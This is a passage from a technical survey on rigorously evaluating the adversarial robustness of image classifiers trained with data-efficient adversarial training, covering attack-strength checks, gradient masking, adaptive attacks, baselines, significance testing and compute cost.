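| GAIRAT | Nothing (unequal weights) | PGD-10 | PGD-20 and 200-step PGD | Scaling the logits lowered accuracy from 53.75 to 43.89 per cent. Under AutoAttack it trailed full training by 8 to 16 points. |
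| Coresets (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | Half of the images | PGD-10 | PGD-50-10 | The ResNet-18's lead of almost four points was over a weak baseline. AutoAttack untested. |
| Pruning (Li, Zhao and colleagues) | 70 per cent of the images (50 per cent on CIFAR-100) | The attacks of TRADES and MART | PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack | All eight pruned networks lost more under AutoAttack than under PGD. One apparent win on CIFAR-100 became a loss. Shorter full training untested. |
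| Part of each batch (Ye and colleagues; Asante and colleagues) | 75 to 80 per cent of the attacks | PGD-10 | PGD-40; PGD-50 | A rerun put the margin rule four points below full training. Both baselines were weak. AutoAttack untested. |
| Fixed subset attacked (Losch and colleagues) | Half of the attacks | PGD-7 ($\ell_2$), PGD-10 ($\ell_\infty$) | AutoAttack | Accuracy fell by 2.7 points in $\ell_2$, and a random half did about as well. Attacking only the hardest tenth gave zero in $\ell_\infty$. |

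### Three ways to overstate a result

A data-efficient method can look better than it is because the attack is too weak for its network, because the fully trained network is poor, or because the difference between the two is noise. Let $T_D$ be the true robust accuracy of the data-efficient network, $T_F$ that of the fully trained network in the same paper, and $T_F^*$ that of a fully trained network with good settings. Let $o_D$ and $o_F$ be the amounts by which the attack overestimates the two networks in the paper. Then

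$$\text{reported lead}=(T_D-T_F^*)+(T_F^*-T_F)+(o_D-o_F)+\text{noise}.$$

Only $T_D-T_F^*$ measures whether the method works. Suppose robust accuracy under the attack is 47 per cent for the data-efficient network and 45 per cent for the fully trained one, but the true values are 42 and 43, and good settings would have brought full training to a true value of 47. The measured lead of two points is then $-5+4+3$. The method is really five points worse than well-tuned full training, but the poor settings add four points to its lead, and the attack adds three more by overestimating the data-efficient network by five points and the fully trained one by two.

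A stronger attack would have corrected GAIRAT's figures, but it can't fix a comparison with a baseline that was trained for too long. It makes sense to check the attack before the baseline and the noise, because changing the attack means measuring every network again.

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) covers most of the attack steps below. The paper describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every one.

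### Fix the budget and the norm

The tester first fixes the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. For a trained classifier, the attacker should know everything, including the weights and the selection rule. Stating these limits makes a claim of robustness testable, because only an attack that stays within them can refute it.

It is easy to exceed the perturbation budget by accident. One defence classifies an image at several resolutions and combines the answers. Researchers who re-evaluated it reported near-zero robustness, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that their perturbations had reached 160/255, twenty times the budget of 8/255. Attacks that stayed within the budget weakened the defence much less. Errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature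 review with a testing tool, describes defences that clean each image with a diffusion model before classifying it, for which the software computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps.

A line or two of code can check the budget by computing the largest pixel change in every saved adversarial example. On the original brightness scale of 0 to 255, that change should be at most 8 (a budget of 8/255), and every pixel should still be between 0 and 255.

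### Attack something that must fail

The same attack, with the same code and settings, should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. The tester then raises the attack budget on the data-efficient network, for example to 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and 128/255. Measured accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should end at zero. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so the classifier has to give them all one label. That label is right for only a tenth of a test set with ten equally sized classes.

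*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that appeared to keep nearly 40 per cent accuracy at this budget. Its developers cited the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but the curve stayed above zero because of a numerically unstable chain of logarithms. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of about 8/255 dropped from the reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

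*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates several such checks. Two need only about ten images and can run before the main attack. One looks for gradients that are exactly zero. The other adds tiny random perturbations and flags a problem if the loss changes by more than 10 per cent on average, because gradients are then too noisy to follow.

They also removed the budget on six published robust networks, and APGD still failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried per network. They conclude that the published evaluations of these networks are unreliable. That may be too strong, since they didn't go on to find new adversarial examples within the budget, but the failures are a good reason to try another loss function.

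### Raise steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling

An attack that stops too early can make a defence look more robust than it is. One defence in the tests by Pintor and colleagues kept 48 per cent accuracy under ten steps of PGD but 0 per cent under 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They expect attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps.

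Accuracy alone can hide an unfinished search, because the loss may still be improving on images that the attack hasn't yet flipped. Pintor and colleagues therefore record the best loss found so far and compute how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ steps. If $B_t$ is the best loss found by step $t$, this share is

$$D=\frac{B_n-B_{n-k}}{B_n-B_0}.$$

With $k=10$, they treat an attack as unfinished if $D$ is above 1 per cent. If an attack has improved the loss by 1.5 in total, including 0.3 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 20 per cent and the attack needs more steps.

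They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries of the time. The code returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the network. On one defence, this discarded a successful attack for 23 per cent of the images. In the two-pixel example from the background section, PGD ends up alternating between two points. If only one of them fools the network, the buggy code's result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. The fix is to return the best point found during the search.

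Restarts help more against some networks than others. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacking each image several times from random starting points can raise the success rate by 10 per cent or more. Melis and colleagues switched AutoAttack's random starts on and off and usually saw a change of 0.1 points or less. A tester can find out how much restarts matter for a particular network by running ten of them on a few hundred images.

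*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* increases the number of attack steps from 10 to 500 and reports that MART's accuracy drops sharply, while its own method stays ahead. But accuracy that stays flat as steps increase is weak evidence of robustness on its own, because GAIRAT's accuracy stayed flat too.

### Change the loss, then run AutoAttack

Whenever a defence changes the training loss, Tramèr and colleagues first suspect that cross-entropy has become a poor objective for the attack. This concern applies to MART, to every weighting scheme, and to methods that mix clean and attacked images.

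In one of their examples, the training loss was the distance between the network's features and a fixed centre for each class, instead of cross-entropy. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24 to 18 per cent, which showed that the attack was flawed. They then minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre directly, and accuracy fell below 0.5 per cent.

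For ordinary classifiers, one test that needs little compute is to run PGD with the logits multiplied by several factors, some above 1 and some below. No single factor works for every network. Multiplying by ten revealed GAIRAT's weakness but made the attack weaker on the network from friendly adversarial training, where Hitaj and colleagues measured 68.63 per cent accuracy, compared with a published 46.79 per cent without scaling. The tester should run the attack with every factor on every network and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly each time.

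The next check is AutoAttack, with a separate score for each of its parts. RobustBench marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if Square leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Comparing the two APGD scores is also informative. On one defence that Pintor and colleagues tested, APGD left 3 per cent accuracy with cross-entropy and 68 per cent with the difference of logits ratio, the reverse of the pattern on GAIRAT.

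AutoAttack alone is not a sufficient evaluation. It had also been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and it succeeded only partially on two of those four.

### Try gradient-free and transferred attacks

A gradient-free attack uses less information than PGD, so it should do worse on nearly every image. If it causes misclassifications on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading. The comparison has to be per image, because two attacks with the same average success rate can fail on different images.

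A gradient-free attack's failure to beat PGD is evidence against gradient masking only if the attack is strong enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at random and comparing the losses. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. But it used only 16 or 32 random samples to estimate a gradient over hundreds of pixels, and an estimate that rough might make SPSA weaker than PGD even on a masked model. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

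Transferred attacks, which try adversarial examples made on one network against another, are well suited to testing data-efficient training. Carlini and colleagues recommend a source network as similar to the target as possible, and a fair comparison already includes a fully trained network of the same architecture. Testing that network's adversarial examples on the data-efficient network takes one forward pass per image. If they fool it on images where a direct attack failed, the direct attack was too weak.

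When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original image, which can spoil this test. A perturbation that failed on the source might still fool the target, so the tester has to save the best attempt instead.

### Design an attack around the selection rule

An adaptive attack starts from a guess about why a particular defence might make standard attacks fail. Almost all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already been tested against attacks meant to be adaptive, but some of those attacks were merely reused after working on an earlier defence. They advise staying close to plain gradient descent with one suitable loss, and adding a component only when the simpler attack fails.

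The loss also has to be consistent, so that a higher value always means the attack is closer to success. One defence gave each class its own detector and predicted the class with the highest score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which can be done by raising every score equally, leaving the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the gap between the score of one wrong class and the highest score among the other classes. With the defence set to reject 5 per cent of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

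A selection rule operates only during training. The finished network is an ordinary classifier, so the attack has to target what the rule did to the weights. Hitaj and colleagues reasoned this way about GAIRAT: it rescales the training loss, so they rescaled the logits. Other rules suggest other attacks, none of which the six cases tried:

- If a rule attacks only some images, compute its score for every test image and spend extra steps and restarts on those it would have left clean. Robustness there had to carry over from other images.
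- If a rule picks images with a small margin, training concentrates on each image's nearest rival class. The tester should target the other eight classes as well.
- If a coreset method selects images with a one-step attack, start PGD from many points inside the box, where a single large step never looked.
- If most training images stay clean, the logits may have grown. Divide them by a range of constants.

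These are guesses, and several will probably fail on any given network. Publishing the failures lets the next tester see which ideas others have already tried.

### Plant an adversarial example and look for it

Even a long list of attacks can share one bug. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, tests the attack code on a network that is certain to have an adversarial example. For each test image the procedure is:

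1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Make random perturbed copies of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the two groups perfectly. Each copy at the limit is then an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

The attack should succeed on at least 95 per cent of images. Random search with the same number of tries should do much worse, or the test is too easy.

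The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. One attack found the planted example only 4 per cent of the time. Its code left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the network changed while the attack ran. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less. Two flawed evaluations also passed. In one, the attack code was sound, but the evaluation gave it the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistake on misclassified images.

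For data-efficient training, the test is most useful when run on both the fully trained network and the data-efficient one. A fair comparison needs an attack that works about equally well on both. Scores of 99 per cent on the fully trained network and 80 per cent on the data-efficient one, for example, would show that the attack doesn't meet this condition.

The test would probably miss a failure like GAIRAT's. If cross-entropy fails there because it averages over several rival classes, a two-class network can't reproduce the problem, because with one rival, cross-entropy and the margin loss have gradients in the same direction. The planted example can therefore supplement the change of loss but can't replace it.

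### Give full training and a random subset the same care

Once the attack is reliable, the tester should train networks on the full data, the selected subset and a random subset, with the same architecture, the same speed-ups and the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and training length. The random subset should have the same size and warm start as the selected one, and the tester should redraw it whenever the method reselects. The tester should then score each method at equal computing time as well as at an equal number of epochs, because stopping full training earlier may save as much time as discarding data.

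Published figures give a rough check on the baseline. In the studies above, ResNet-18 networks trained with full adversarial training scored between 44 and 49 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A baseline below that range needs an explanation before a method is credited with beating it. Carlini and colleagues insist on using the lower score for a competing method when a later evaluation has reduced it.

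Because of robust overfitting, every method's checkpoint should be chosen on held-out images by the same rule. The attack used to choose it also matters. Li, Liang and colleagues chose TRADES checkpoints with PGD-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. In some runs the chosen network was far less robust under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, mainly because AutoAttack's Square attack found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Selecting by PGD can therefore favour the epochs in which masking is worst. Running targeted APGD on the held-out images for the best few checkpoints would reduce that risk.

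### Allow for sampling error and for training runs

A test set is a sample, so a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 40 per cent on 10,000 images this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0049,$$

or about 0.5 points. For the difference between two independent scores, the errors combine to $0.49\times\sqrt2\approx0.7$ points. The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, about 1.4 points, to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 1,000 test images the requirement rises to 4.3 points.

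Two networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their results aren't independent. A paired test accounts for this. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the data-efficient network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the fully trained network does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and if the two networks are equally robust, its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

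Suppose the networks get 4,080 and 4,000 of 10,000 images right and disagree on 1,000, with $b=540$ and $c=460$. The standard error is $\sqrt{1{,}000}/10{,}000$, or 0.32 points, so the 0.8-point lead is 2.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 per cent of the time. The same lead would not be significant if the scores were independent. A paired test requires the result for every image, so those results are worth publishing with the code.

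This calculation shows whether two particular networks differ, but a claim about a training method also covers networks trained with other random seeds, which have different weights and scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages over $r$ runs each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/r}$. With $s=0.6$ points, the spread that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for random-start FGSM, the smallest difference that can be established is about 1.4 points with three runs per method and about 0.9 with five. These figures use Student's $t$ distribution because so few runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. One run per method can't establish a difference between the methods, because $s$ can't be estimated from it.

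Averages can mislead when a method sometimes collapses. If nine runs score 45 per cent and one scores zero, the mean is 40.5 per cent, which no run scored. Every run's score should therefore appear alongside the mean, and estimating how often a method collapses takes far more than five runs.

### Report each class and the total cost

Overall accuracy can stay the same while one class loses most of its robustness, and a selection rule makes this more likely by taking more images from some classes than from others. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so an accuracy of 40 per cent on one class has a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparing ten classes also makes it more likely that at least one will show a large change by chance. After a standard correction for this, two independent scores for the same class have to differ by about six points for the change to be statistically significant.

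Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weak spots within classes. They give a wrong label to 1 per cent of the training images, chosen from those near the decision boundary, and train as usual. They then attack the images that the network has learned to mislabel, trying to make it predict the original label. After full adversarial training, this attack succeeded on 91.10 per cent of those images at 8/255, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82 per cent of normal images.

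The gap overstates how fragile real images are. A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so the attack pushes the network towards an answer supported by everything else it has learned. But the average reveals little about the weakest images. A more direct check for a data-efficient method is to report robust accuracy separately for test images the selection rule would have chosen and those it would have skipped.

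The reported compute should include everything the method needs: the warm start, every reselection, any network trained to rank the images, the altered copies used for scoring, and the tuning. It is useful to report both the running time on one machine and the number of forward and backward passes, since a large gap between them suggests slow code.

### What thorough testing takes

This testing could take more computation than the method saves. Melis and colleagues timed AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one graphics card. The table gives the cumulative time in seconds after each attack was added.

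| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 20 | 139 | 308 | 548 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 74 | 556 | 1,258 | 2,449 |

At these rates, the full test set of 10,000 images takes about 1.5 hours on the small network and 6.8 hours on the large one. That is about 30 and 15 per cent of the time Dolatabadi and colleagues needed to train similar networks on all the data, though on different machines. The objection is stronger for single-step training. Wong and colleagues trained a network in 12 minutes, so testing it would take more than seven times as long. But the researchers who propose a method have to establish its robustness only once, and its users save time on every network they train.

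Five runs each of full training, the selected subset and a random subset make 15 small networks, which would keep the card busy for about 23 hours. A cheaper minimum is possible:

- Run the two APGD attacks on all test images for all 15 networks. This takes just under six hours.
- Run Square on 1,000 images for one network per method, at about four minutes each.
- Run PGD-20 with four different logit factors on the same three networks. Each run should take less than a minute.

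The total is a little over six hours. The shortcut relies on Melis and colleagues' finding that the two APGD attacks are enough for ordinary robust networks. If Square or the scaled PGD flips several images that survived APGD, the shortcut is no longer safe, and the tester needs to run the full AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

The choice of attack code also affects the result. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets bias robustness tests. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing implementations under equal conditions, so a tester can choose one that others have already checked.

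Adaptive attacks mainly take expert time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long re-implementing the defences in their 2018 study as attacking them, so authors who release code and trained networks remove much of the work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate the design of the attacks, because each has to fit its defence, but they had fixed tools like AutoAttack in mind. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write the attacks themselves, measuring how often each attack succeeds against a published image defence, and describes the task as hard but within reach. A model that can do it could try dozens of ideas against a new selection rule, and the planted-example test would help to catch bugs in its code.
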